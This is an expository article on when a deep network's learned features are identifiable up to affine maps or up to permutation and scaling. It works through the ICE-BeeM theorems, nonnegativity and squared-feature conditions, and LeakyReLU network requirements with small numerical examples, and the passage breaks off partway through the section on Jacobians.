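# When a deep network's learned features are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift

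## What it means for learned features to be identifiable

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different probability distributions over the data. Anyone who knew the distribution exactly, as one would after infinitely many observations, could then work out the parameters. A normal distribution with mean m and variance v is identifiable, since no other pair of values gives the same curve. If a modeller instead writes the mean as a sum a + b, the sum is still identifiable but a and b are not. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and a = 2, b = 3 give the same curve, so more data does not help to choose between them.

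Deep neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. A network's feature extractor, f, maps an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, to a vector of n numbers, called its features, and the network computes its output from them. Researchers also train small classifiers on these features, compare the features between models, and look for single features that people can interpret. Whether their findings hold beyond the one network depends on whether another network with the same output distribution must have the same features. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, note that such questions were uncommon in deep learning before 2016. Theorems now answer them for several kinds of model.

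### Weights, features and latent variables

Under the classical definition, a model is identifiable if equal distributions imply equal parameters. A network's parameters are its weights, and it fails this condition because different weights can give the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units might have the output 2h(3x + 1) + 5h(x − 2), where h is the activation function. Swapping the two units, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, gives 5h(x − 2) + 2h(3x + 1), which is the same function with the weights in a different order. A layer of 100 hidden units can be reordered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

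The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that a network's weights can change in ways other than reordering without affecting its output. With some activations, for example, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. A theorem that required equal weights would therefore be false for nearly every network in use, so Roeder and colleagues compare the feature extractors as functions of the input, regardless of the weights that implement them.

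Even when compared as functions, the features of two networks with the same output distribution seldom have to be equal, so identifiability is defined up to a class of maps. Features are identifiable up to such a class if, for any two parameter settings with the same output distribution and features f and f′, some map m in the class satisfies f(x) = m(f′(x)) for every x. A smaller class gives a stronger result. The definition applies only when the distributions agree exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that separately trained models almost never meet this condition.

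A more ambitious goal is to recover the latent variables, the unobserved quantities assumed to have generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use "statistical identifiability" for features that are the same in every optimal solution, and "structural identifiability" for features that match the true latents. They trace the structural notion to the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl in 1950.

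One of their examples is a straight line fitted to data from a curved relationship. The best-fitting slope is unique, so every analyst with enough data gets the same number, even though the true relationship has no single slope. Likewise, agreement between networks is not evidence that their features are the real causes of the data. Recovery does imply agreement, because two networks that both recover the latents up to some group of maps also agree with each other up to that group. If the true data-generating process belongs to the model family, it can take the place of the second network, and a theorem about agreement then becomes a theorem about recovery.

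Papers differ on how literally they take the "true" latents. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls recovering them up to their order the gold standard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead treats ground-truth variables as formal reference points that specify which distinctions an observer could recover from the available variation. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but on the second, an identifiability theorem describes a class of internal structures consistent with the evidence rather than one correct set of concepts.

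### Affine equivalence and permutation-and-scaling equivalence

Two classes of maps cover most of the theory. Two feature extractors are affinely equivalent if f(x) = A f′(x) + c for a matrix A and a vector c. Each feature of one network may then be a blend of all the features of the other. They are permutation-and-scaling equivalent if each feature of one network equals a single feature of the other, times a nonzero number, plus a constant:

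f_i(x) = a_i f′_σ(i)(x) + c_i,

where σ is a reordering of the features. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, call the two properties weak and strong identifiability.

The strong version is a special case of the weak one, in which A is a scaled permutation matrix, meaning that it has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) writes this matrix as a product ΛΠ, where Π reorders the features and the diagonal matrix Λ rescales them. When A is invertible, each relation is symmetric and divides the parameter settings into equivalence classes. Identifiability up to the relation means that the output distribution determines the class but not the exact setting within it.

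Suppose a network assigns three inputs the feature values in the second column below.

| Input | Original (f′₁, f′₂) | Affine: (f′₁ + f′₂, f′₁ − f′₂ + 5) | Permutation and scaling: (2f′₂ + 1, −3f′₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 6) | (1, −3) |
| b | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 0) |
| c | (2, 3) | (5, 4) | (7, −6) |

Both new networks keep all the information, since one can solve for the original values. But in the affine column, inputs a and b both have the value 1 on the first feature, although they differed on both original features. Someone interpreting that feature from its high-scoring inputs would describe it differently from either original feature. In the last column, the features have a different order, scale and origin, and one has the opposite sign, but each still ranks the inputs in the same order as one of the original features, or in reverse. *Disentanglement via Mechanism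 Sparsity Regularization* (2021) uses "disentangled" for a learned model whose features correspond one-to-one with those of the true model in this way.

The right measure of agreement also depends on the equivalence class. A common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between two sets of features after the best one-to-one matching. It equals 1 when the sets differ only by permutation and scaling. But the affine mixture in the table scores only about 0.71 if f′₁ and f′₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even though a linear regression would recover each original feature perfectly. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that a metric gives systematically wrong scores when applied outside the equivalence class it suits.

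### The rotation ambiguity of a dot product

Mixing arises so often because so many models use their features only inside a dot product. A classifier, for instance, has a vector g(y) for each label y, and the probability of the label depends on f(x)·g(y). Choose any invertible matrix M, replace f by Mf, and replace g by M⁻ᵀg, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. Then

(M f(x))·(M⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y),

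because Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ cancel. With f(x) = (1, 2) and g(y) = (3, 1) the dot product is 5. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new vectors are (3, 2) and (3, −2), and their dot product is 9 − 4 = 5. If M is a rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, and the change amounts to turning both sets of vectors by the same angle. The general case also allows stretching and shearing, but the name "rotation" has stuck to the whole ambiguity.

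The freedom is large in word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K free directions for vectors of length K, or 90,000 when K = 300. The paper removes this freedom by fixing K of the context vectors at linearly independent values. This works because the identity is the only linear map that leaves K linearly independent vectors of length K unchanged.

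This ambiguity can make comparisons between embeddings unreliable. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, observe that training determines the word vectors only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. Such a matrix can change the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which the usual tests of quality rely on. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. The matrix M above turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have cosine 0.71, and the fit to the text is as good as before. Carrington and colleagues conclude that one embedding's apparent superiority over another may largely reflect an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

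The constant c in the two equivalences arises similarly. In a model where the probability of x given y is proportional to exp(−f(x)·g(y)), adding c to every feature vector multiplies this expression by exp(−c·g(y)). That factor does not depend on x, so normalising the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels it.

### Linear probes and single features

How much harm mixing does depends on how the features are used. A linear probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains why such probes are safe. If an invertible affine map m turns the old features into the new ones, composing the old probe with the inverse of m produces a new probe that gives every input the same score as before. The new probe is still linear because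 composing an affine map with a weighted sum gives another weighted sum plus a constant.

In the table above, a probe that reads off f′₁ becomes (f₁ + f₂ − 5)/2 on the affinely mixed features. It still returns the correct values, 1, 0 and 2, for the three inputs, but it now needs both features instead of one. A researcher who allowed only single-feature probes would find the property in the original network and miss it in the mixed one, although the two networks behave identically. Lee and Kondor found the same with quadratic probes. Full quadratic probes, converted to the new coordinates by formula, reproduced their scores to machine precision, while probes restricted to a few terms failed under the same change.

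*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a general criterion that covers both cases. It considers all pairs of feature extractor and output layer that compute the same predictor. A property of the features is identifiable from the predictor exactly when it holds for all of these pairs or for none. All the pairs have the same expected loss, so the training objective alone cannot distinguish them. If the pairs differ by invertible affine maps, "some linear probe recovers tense" is identifiable, but "feature 7 encodes tense" is not. Even the weaker claim "some single feature encodes tense" requires the pairs to differ only by permutation and scaling.

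Khemakhem and colleagues say that affine equivalence may be enough for ordinary classification. Their example of a task that needs more is causal discovery by testing whether an observed variable is independent of a recovered latent variable. A rotated latent mixes several true latents, so it can depend on the observed variable even when one of those true latents does not, and the test then gives the wrong answer.

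### Mathematical terms in the theorems

LeakyReLU is the activation function h(t) = max(0, t) + α min(0, t), with a slope α between 0 and 1. For α = 0.1 it maps 3 to 3 and −3 to −0.3. The plain ReLU has α = 0 and maps every negative number to 0, so one cannot recover a negative input from its output.

In the network f(x₁, x₂) = (h(x₁ + x₂), h(x₁ − x₂)) with α = 0.1, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the plane into four wedges, and f is linear on each. Where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, the output is (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Where only x₁ + x₂ is positive, it is (x₁ + x₂, 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂). A map is piecewise affine if it is linear plus a constant on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. This includes f and any other network of affine layers with ReLU or LeakyReLU activations.

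The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Row i contains the rates at which feature i changes with each input coordinate. At the point (2, 1), the small network's Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At (1, 2), which is in a different wedge, the rows are (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1).

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Both Jacobians have rank 2, the highest possible for their size ("full rank"), so any small movement of the input changes the features. With ReLU instead of LeakyReLU, the second row at (1, 2) would be (0, 0) and the rank would fall to 1. Moving the input from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9) would then leave both features unchanged.

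Functions, like vectors, are linearly independent if no combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is zero everywhere. The functions t and 2t are not linearly independent, because twice the first minus the second is zero. The functions t and t + 1 are, but their difference is the constant 1. Some theorems need a stronger property, independence together with the constant, which requires that no such combination is constant. It matters because the proofs use differences between vectors. If g(t) = (t, t + 1), every difference g(t) − g(t₀) has the form (s, s), so all the differences lie on a single line even though the two functions are linearly independent.

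### The two steps of most proofs

Most proofs begin by deriving an affine relation from the equality of the two distributions. Suppose the logarithm of the probability consists of f(x)·g(y), up to sign, plus terms that depend on x alone or on y alone. Write the equation for two values y₁ and y₀ and subtract. The terms in x alone cancel, and what remains is

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)) + b₁,

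where b₁ is a number that does not depend on x. Repeating this for n values y₁, …, y_n gives n equations. Stacked as rows, they read L f(x) = L′ f′(x) + b. The proof now needs L to be invertible, and that is the purpose of the diversity condition: the vectors g(y) must differ in enough directions to span the feature space. Multiplying by the inverse of L gives f(x) = A f′(x) + c, with A = L⁻¹L′ and c = L⁻¹b. If the values of f themselves vary in all n directions, A is invertible as well.

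The two networks' features can now differ by at most an affine map, regardless of how the networks differ internally. The dot product alone cannot narrow this down further, because every invertible M gives the same output. The next step is therefore to restrict the features, the latents or the output layer, and to show that A can satisfy the restriction only if it is a scaled permutation matrix.

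Suppose two latents fill a square, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other, and suppose the learned features must fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. An invertible affine map with matrix A turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides point along the columns of A. Those sides are parallel to the axes only if each column has a single nonzero entry. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* proves the same result for any number of latents. Under its assumptions, no two rows of A can have nonzero entries in the same column. Each row must then have only one nonzero entry, because if a row had two or more, all the other rows would be zero in those columns, the columns would be multiples of one another, and A would not be invertible.

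*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches the same result algebraically, in a model where each latent z appears together with its square. The matrix first splits into one block for each pair (z, z²), and then the entries that couple z to z² vanish. They must vanish because if a learned latent were az + bz² with b nonzero, its square would contain z⁴, which no linear combination of z and z² can produce.

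The restriction must be one that mixing the features would violate, and some natural restrictions don't meet this condition. For example, requiring the features to be independent and standard normal does not make them identifiable, because any rotation of two independent standard normal variables gives two independent standard normal variables.

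## Conditional energy-based models: from an affine ambiguity to permutation and scaling

An energy-based model assigns each input a number, called its energy, and makes inputs with lower energy more probable. In a conditional version, the energy also depends on a second observed quantity y, such as a class label or a time segment. Khemakhem and colleagues analysed one such model, ICE-BeeM ("identifiable conditional energy-based deep models"). Their first theorem shows that its features are identifiable up to an affine map. The second gives two restrictions, either of which narrows the ambiguity to permutation and scaling. The third shows that the unrestricted model can approximate almost any conditional density, but only if the number of features can grow, which the second theorem does not allow.

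### The model and a small example

A network f maps each input x, a vector of d numbers, to n features, and a second network g maps y to n numbers. The energy is their dot product, so the density of x given y is

p(x|y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y).

The normalising constant Z(y) is the integral of exp(−f(x)·g(y)) over all inputs. Dividing by it makes the total probability 1, and the model allows only weights for which Z(y) is finite. Nobody can compute this integral for inputs as large as images, but some training methods avoid it, including denoising score matching and flow contrastive estimation, the two that Khemakhem and colleagues used. The theorems do not depend on the training method, because they assume two networks that have the same density.

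For example, two independent waiting times x₁ and x₂ might be exponentially distributed, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ that depend on y. Their joint density is λ₁λ₂ exp(−λ₁x₁ − λ₂x₂) for x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. This has the form above, with f(x) = (x₁, x₂), g(y) = (λ₁, λ₂) and Z(y) = 1/(λ₁λ₂). A second model could have f′(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + 5, x₂) and g′(y) = (λ₁, λ₂ − λ₁).

| Value of y | g(y) | Z(y) | g′(y) | Z′(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
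| y₀ | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | e⁻⁵ |
| y₁ | (2, 1) | 1/2 | (2, −1) | e⁻¹⁰/2 |
| y₂ | (1, 3) | 1/3 | (1, 2) | e⁻⁵/3 |

In every row, f′(x)·g′(y) equals f(x)·g(y) plus 5λ₁. The extra term does not depend on x, so the normalising constant absorbs it, and the two models have the same density. Their features still differ, because the first feature of f′ mixes both waiting times.

### The affine relation

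The first theorem requires the feature extractor f to be differentiable with a full-rank Jacobian, and g to satisfy the diversity condition. Here, that condition means that there are n + 1 values y₀, y₁, …, y_n for which the n differences g(y₁) − g(y₀), …, g(y_n) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Both requirements apply to every parameter setting the model allows. Under these conditions, if two settings give the same density, their feature extractors f and f′ satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) + c for some vector c and some matrix A of rank at least min(n, d).

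To prove this, take logarithms of the two equal densities and change the signs:

f(x)·g(y) + log Z(y) = f′(x)·g′(y) + log Z′(y).

This holds for every x and y. Write it once for y_l, where l is any of 1, …, n, and once for y₀, and subtract the second equation from the first:

f(x)·(g(y_l) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y_l) − g′(y₀)) + b_l,

where

b_l = log(Z′(y_l)/Z(y_l)) − log(Z′(y₀)/Z(y₀)).

The number b_l contains only normalising constants, so it does not depend on x. (The published proof gives log Z the opposite sign, which inverts the ratios in b_l but leaves the argument intact.)

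Stack these n equations as in the previous section, with the differences of g as the rows of L and those of g′ as the rows of L′:

L f(x) = L′ f′(x) + b.

The diversity condition makes L invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x) + c, where A = L⁻¹L′ and c = L⁻¹b. The shift c therefore comes entirely from the normalising constants.

In the waiting-time example, L has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and L′ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). The ratios Z′/Z are e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁵, so b = (−10 + 5, −5 + 5) = (−5, 0). A therefore has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and c = (−5, 0). With f′(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + 5, x₂), we get Af′(x) + c = (x₁, x₂), as expected.

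Differentiating f(x) = A f′(x) + c with respect to x gives the Jacobian of f as A times the Jacobian of f′. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, and the Jacobian of f is an n × d matrix of full rank, so the rank of A is at least min(n, d). A is therefore invertible when there are no more features than input coordinates. The Jacobian needs to have full rank at only one point. Without any rank condition, A could be the zero matrix, and a constant f would count as related to any f′. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore call the relation without such a condition "potentially meaningless".

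If n is greater than d, the Jacobian no longer guarantees that A is invertible, but A is still invertible if there are n + 1 inputs x₀, …, x_n for which the n differences f(x_l) − f(x₀) are linearly independent. Each difference equals A times the corresponding difference of f′, so A must have rank n. Two features can meet this condition with only one input coordinate. For example, if f(x) = (x, x²), the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give the differences (1, 1) and (2, 4), which are linearly independent.

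The same n + 1 inputs also determine how g and g′ are related. Subtracting the logarithmic equation at one input from the equation at another, with y fixed, cancels both normalising constants, because they depend only on y. This leaves g(y) = B g′(y) for a matrix B. Weak identifiability, as Khemakhem and colleagues define it, allows a shift in both f and g, but in this model the shift in g is always zero.

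The theorem assumes that the two densities are equal everywhere, but the proof uses their equality only at n + 1 values of y, for every x. If the densities differ slightly at those values, L⁻¹ multiplies the differences between the log-densities, so the affine relation can fail badly when the vectors g(y_l) − g(y₀) are nearly linearly dependent.

### When the conditioning values are too few or too alike

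If g is constant, all the differences are zero, and the density depends on x only through one weighted sum of the features. Any other features with the same weighted sum give the same density, so the features of a model without a conditioning variable are not identifiable, however much data one has.

A weaker version of the same problem arises when g varies in too few directions. Suppose the three pairs of rates in the example were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The differences from the first pair, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on a line, and the energy is the common rate times x₁ + x₂. The features f′(x) = (x₁ + x₁², x₂ − x₁²) have the same sum as x₁ and x₂, so with the same g they give the same density. The Jacobian of f′ has full rank for all nonnegative inputs, yet no affine map takes (x₁, x₂) to f′(x).

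When y is a label, the condition also limits the number of features, n. K labels give K − 1 differences from the first one, so n can be at most K − 1, or nine for the ten handwritten digits. In some of their image experiments, Khemakhem and colleagues trained networks with 50 features on eight classes, so the theorem does not apply to those networks. A continuous y, such as a time or a temperature, does not impose this limit because it can take infinitely many values.

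### Features that fill the nonnegative orthant

The second theorem assumes that n is at most d, so A is invertible, and that the features satisfy one of two further conditions. The simpler condition is that the features are never negative and take every combination of nonnegative values. Their range is then the nonnegative orthant, which for two features is the upper right quarter of the plane.

A 45-degree rotation shows why this helps. It moves (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which is still in the quadrant, but moves (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). Since f′ fills the quadrant, f′(x) = (0, 1) for some input x, and at that input the rotated network would have a negative feature. Every other nontrivial rotation also pushes at least one axis out of the quadrant. A general proof must also exclude stretches and shears.

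The two networks' features are related by f(x) = A f′(x) + c. Because f′ fills the orthant, for every t ≥ 0 there is an input with f′(x) = t e_j, where e_j is the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. At that input, f(x) is t times column j of A, plus c. If the column had a negative entry, the corresponding feature of f would be negative for large enough t, which is impossible. So A has no negative entries. The same argument with the networks swapped, using f′(x) = A⁻¹(f(x) − c), shows that A⁻¹ has no negative entries either.

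Very few matrices without negative entries have inverses without negative entries. The product of A and A⁻¹ is the identity, so row k of A has dot product zero with every column of A⁻¹ except column k. If neither matrix has negative entries, every term in these dot products must be zero. Wherever row k of A has a positive entry, the other n − 1 columns of A⁻¹ must therefore have a zero in the matching position.

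Suppose row k of A had positive entries in two positions. Then n − 1 columns of A⁻¹ would have zeros in both positions, so they would lie in a space of dimension n − 2. This is impossible, because the columns of an invertible matrix are linearly independent. With n = 2, for instance, a row (1, 1) in A would force one column of A⁻¹ to be (0, 0). Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry. No two rows can have theirs in the same column, since they would be multiples of each other and A would not be invertible. So A is a scaled permutation matrix.

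The conclusion is slightly stronger than permutation-and-scaling equivalence. All the scales are positive, so no feature can change sign, and the shift is zero, because features shifted by a constant would no longer fill exactly the same orthant. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which each feature has its own minimum and the features fill the region above these minima. That version allows shifts, because the two networks' minima can differ.

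The argument requires the features to fill the orthant, not just to be nonnegative. If we remove the 5 from the earlier example, so that f′(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), both networks have nonnegative features and the same density, but the features of f′ are still mixed. The network f′ violates the condition because its first feature is never smaller than its second. Its values fill only the cone between the horizontal axis and the diagonal, so no input gives (0, 1). The inverse matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), has a negative entry but still maps every point in this cone to nonnegative values.

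Two networks can also differ by a rotation if the features of both fill narrower cones. Suppose the features of one network fill the wedge between 30 and 60 degrees from the horizontal axis. The wedge can turn by up to 30 degrees in either direction and remain in the quadrant, so nonnegativity rules out only larger rotations.

The proof does not depend on how often different combinations of features occur, so the features may be strongly correlated, provided that every combination is possible. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for representations that minimise a measure of total activity. In its setting, the optimal representation gives each source of variation its own units if the data include every combination of the sources' highest and lowest values, even if the sources are statistically dependent.

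Researchers have also used nonnegative features in contrastive learning, which trains a single network f by comparing the features of pairs of inputs. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that if the training objective depends only on similarities such as f(x)·f(x′), where x′ is a second input, any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. Because f is on both sides of the dot product, there is no separate g to undo a stretch or a shear. Rotations can still mix the features, but a nonnegativity constraint is a way to exclude them.

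### Nonnegative features with a penalty on activity

The orthant condition applies to both networks in the comparison. In a variant, *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) applies it to the true latent variables alone and requires only that the learned features be nonnegative. Given a class label, the n latents are independent and exponentially distributed, as in the waiting-time example, with rates that depend on the class. The input is an unknown invertible function of the latents. A network with n nonnegative features and a linear output layer learns to predict the class from the input.

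They first show that in the best possible solution the features equal A z, where z is the vector of latents and A is an invertible matrix. Since the latents fill the orthant and the features are nonnegative, A has no negative entries. The argument about A⁻¹ no longer applies, because the learned features may fill only part of the orthant. So A could still be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which mixed the waiting times above.

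To exclude it, Zhou and Klindt choose the solution with the least activity, measured by the average sum of squared features. All the solutions compared must have the same within-class variance, C (averaged over the classes and summed over the features), because otherwise shrinking every feature would reduce the activity.

The calculation depends on a special property of the exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Let r_i be the mean of latent i within a class, and let E denote an average over classes. The average squared activity is the variance within classes plus the average squared class mean. The variance is Σ_j Σ_i A_ji² E[r_i²], which is C by assumption. Expanding the squared class means gives the same sum again, plus cross terms, so the total is

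2C + 2 Σ_j Σ_{i<k} A_ji A_jk E[r_i r_k].

No cross term can be negative, so the activity is smallest, at 2C, when all of them are zero. This happens only if no row of A has two nonzero entries. Since A is invertible, it is then a scaled permutation matrix. For example, if E[r₁²] = E[r₂²] = 1 and C = 2, the unmixed features have activity 4. The mixing matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), rescaled to the same variance, gives 4 + (4/3)E[r₁r₂].

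Zhou and Klindt tested the result in simulations with five latents and 100 classes. They replaced the activity constraint with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. After a million training updates, the MCC between learned features and true latents was 0.994 with weight decay and 0.829 without it. In both cases a linear regression recovered the latents almost perfectly, so the penalty improved the MCC by removing mixing between latents. In a separate comparison, all 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.9 with the strongest weight decay, compared with 3 of 10 without it.

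The range of the latents also mattered. Flipping the sign of each latent with probability 0.1, so that they no longer stayed in the orthant, reduced the MCC to 0.770. Flipping with probability 0.5 reduced it to 0.049.

A network with a linear output, whose features could be negative, still reached an MCC of 0.968 under weight decay, which the theorem does not neatly explain. If A may have negative entries, the cross terms can be negative too, and mixing could then reduce the activity below 2C. Weight decay evidently differs from the theorem's constraint and may favour unmixed features for some other reason. Zhou and Klindt caution that the simulations do not test whether each assumption is necessary.

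They also assume that the product of the rates is the same for every class, which makes the normalising constant Z(y) the same too. If Z(y) differs between classes, the correct class probabilities contain a separate constant for each class, and an output layer without such constants cannot reproduce them. In the simulations, a large violation reduced the MCC to 0.662, and adding one adjustable constant per class brought it back to 0.962.

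### Features paired with their squares

The other restriction in the second theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues allows negative features but changes the energy by pairing each feature with its square. The vector (f₁, …, f_n) becomes (f₁, …, f_n, f₁², …, f_n²), so g has 2n outputs. For example, if x is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, both depending on y, its density is proportional to exp(mx/v − x²/(2v)). The feature is x itself, and the two outputs of g are −m/v and 1/(2v).

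The theorem requires that n be at most d and that f be differentiable with a full-rank Jacobian. f must also be surjective, meaning that every vector of n real numbers is f(x) for some x. The diversity condition now concerns vectors of length 2n, so it requires 2n + 1 values of y.

The subtraction argument works as before and shows that the augmented vectors of the two networks are affinely related. Pick one feature f_i of the first network, and write u_j for the features f′_j(x) of the second. The relation includes one equation for f_i and another for its square:

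f_i(x) = Σ_j (a_j u_j + b_j u_j²) + α,

f_i(x)² = Σ_j (p_j u_j + q_j u_j²) + β.

The square of the first right-hand side must equal the second:

(Σ_j (a_j u_j + b_j u_j²) + α)² = Σ_j (p_j u_j + q_j u_j²) + β.

The left side contains fourth powers and products of different features, while the right side contains neither. The proof removes them in five steps.

1. Choose an input at which all the u_j are zero. The equation becomes α² = β.

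2. For a number t, choose an input at which u_l = t and the other features are zero. The equation becomes (a_l t + b_l t² + α)² = p_l t + q_l t² + β. Divide by t⁴ and let t go to infinity. The left side tends to b_l² and the right side to 0, so b_l = 0. This holds for every l, and no squares remain in the formula for f_i.

3. With b_l = 0 and β = α², the same equation reads a_l² t² + 2α a_l t = p_l t + q_l t². It holds for every t, so p_l = 2α a_l and q_l = a_l².

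4. Substitute these values into the full equation. Everything cancels except (Σ_j a_j u_j)² = Σ_j a_j² u_j². Now choose an input at which two features, u_j and u_l, equal 1 and the rest are zero. This gives (a_j + a_l)² = a_j² + a_l², so 2a_j a_l = 0. At most one of the coefficients a_1, …, a_n can therefore be nonzero.

5. Each feature of f now depends on at most one feature of f′. Collect the coefficients a_j for all n features into an n × n matrix, so that f(x) equals this matrix times f′(x), plus a constant vector. The Jacobian of f has rank n, so the matrix must have rank n too. Each row then has exactly one nonzero entry, in a different column from the others, and the matrix is a scaled permutation.

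The first four steps use surjectivity because each sets the features of f′ to convenient values, and some input must produce those values. The second step needs arbitrarily large feature values.

This is more than the result requires. Both sides of the long equation are polynomials in u₁, …, u_n, and two polynomials that agree on a small ball have the same coefficients. Comparing coefficients then gives b_j = 0 and a_j a_l = 0. If f′ is continuously differentiable and its Jacobian has rank n at some point, its image contains a small ball around its value there. So the conclusion holds for such features even when they are bounded.

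The limit on n is harder to avoid. Suppose the input has one coordinate and there are two features, f′(x) = (max(0, x), min(0, x)). Let f₁ = f′₁ + f′₂ and f₂ = f′₁ + 2f′₂. At least one of f′₁ and f′₂ is zero at every x, so the cross terms vanish when we square, giving f₁² = f′₁² + f′₂² and f₂² = f′₁² + 4f′₂². The four augmented features of f are then an invertible linear function of those of f′, so a suitable g gives both models the same density. If one model's g satisfies the diversity condition, so does the other's. But f₁(x) = x, which is not a rescaled copy of either max(0, x) or min(0, x). The fourth step fails because no input makes both features of f′ equal to 1.

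The larger number of conditioning values is also a real restriction. Consider two independent normal features whose means depend on y and whose variances are always 1. The coefficients of the squares are the same for every y, so the differences of g have zeros in half their positions and cannot span all four dimensions. Rotating the features and their means together leaves f₁² + f₂² unchanged and gives the same density. No matter how many values y takes, the features therefore cannot be separated unless their variances also change with y.

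With ten labels, the squared route requires 2n + 1 ≤ 10, so it covers at most four features, while the nonnegative route covers up to nine. The trade-off is partly that the nonnegative route needs less variation in y but, in exchange, requires the features to cover the whole orthant.

### Universal approximation and the limit on the number of features

The third theorem is about what the model can express. Suppose x and y range over compact sets (closed and bounded sets, for vectors of real numbers) and p(x|y) is positive. Then for any error ε > 0, we can choose the number of features n and the weights so that the model's density is within ε of p(x|y) everywhere.

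The proof approximates log p(x|y), assuming it is continuous and bounded. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, sums of products f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_n(x)g_n(y) can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of x and y on compact sets. Neural networks can approximate each f_i and g_i. Taking exponentials to return to the density increases the error by at most a constant factor.

Khemakhem and colleagues stress that their first theorem puts no limit on the number of features, n, because n may have to exceed the number of input coordinates, d. In the normal example with varying mean and variance, the original model without squares needs two features, x and x², for a single coordinate. Their second theorem, which guarantees identifiability up to permutation and scaling, does not cover n greater than d, so it applies only to models that may be too small to fit the data exactly. Such a model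 can still have identifiable features in the formal sense. But when no parameter setting matches the true density, two equally good fits may have different densities, and the theorem does not apply to such a pair.

The assumptions about range also conflict. A continuous function on a compact set is bounded, so its values cannot fill the orthant or the whole space. This conflict is easier to fix, since the polynomial argument above handles bounded features on the squared route. Nonnegative features can be required to fill a rectangular box instead of the orthant. The previous section's argument about squares and parallelograms then gives the same conclusion, except that a feature may change sign.

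A finite set of labels also causes a difficulty for the first theorem. To represent arbitrary densities for K labels, the approximation proof gives g a separate output for each label, which takes K features, but the diversity condition allows at most K − 1. A different construction would not solve this in general, because K vectors of length K − 1 are always linearly dependent. Some combination of the K log-densities, with coefficients not all zero, would therefore have to be constant in x, and most sets of K densities do not meet that requirement.

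Adding a term f₀(x) that does not depend on y to the energy closes this gap. This term can represent the density for one label, and K − 1 features can then represent how the other densities differ from it. The subtraction argument still works because f₀(x) cancels, like everything else that does not depend on y. Khemakhem and colleagues include a factor of this kind in the latent-variable version of their model, where it lets the latents depend on one another.

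## LeakyReLU networks that meet the conditions, and the linear independence of their features

The theorems in the previous section require f to have a full-rank Jacobian and g to satisfy the diversity condition. These are conditions on functions, but anyone building a network chooses its widths, activations and weights. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore give two propositions that turn the conditions on f and g into conditions on the weights of a fully connected LeakyReLU network. The proposition about f is true after small corrections. The proposition about g is false as stated, because some very small networks meet all its assumptions but violate the diversity condition. Adding a condition on where the output units bend makes it true.

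Layer l of such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_l, adds a bias to each entry and applies LeakyReLU with slope α. Every weight matrix must have full rank. For f, the layer widths must either never increase or never decrease with depth. For g, the widths may go up and down, but if a widening layer has k inputs, any k rows of W_l must be linearly independent.

### The Jacobian of f on each linear region

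Call the number that enters a unit's activation its pre-activation. At an input x where no pre-activation is zero, each unit multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or by α, and it keeps the same factor for all nearby inputs. Put the factors of layer l on the diagonal of a matrix V_l. Near x, the network is then an affine map with Jacobian

J = V_L W_L ⋯ V₂ W₂ V₁ W₁.

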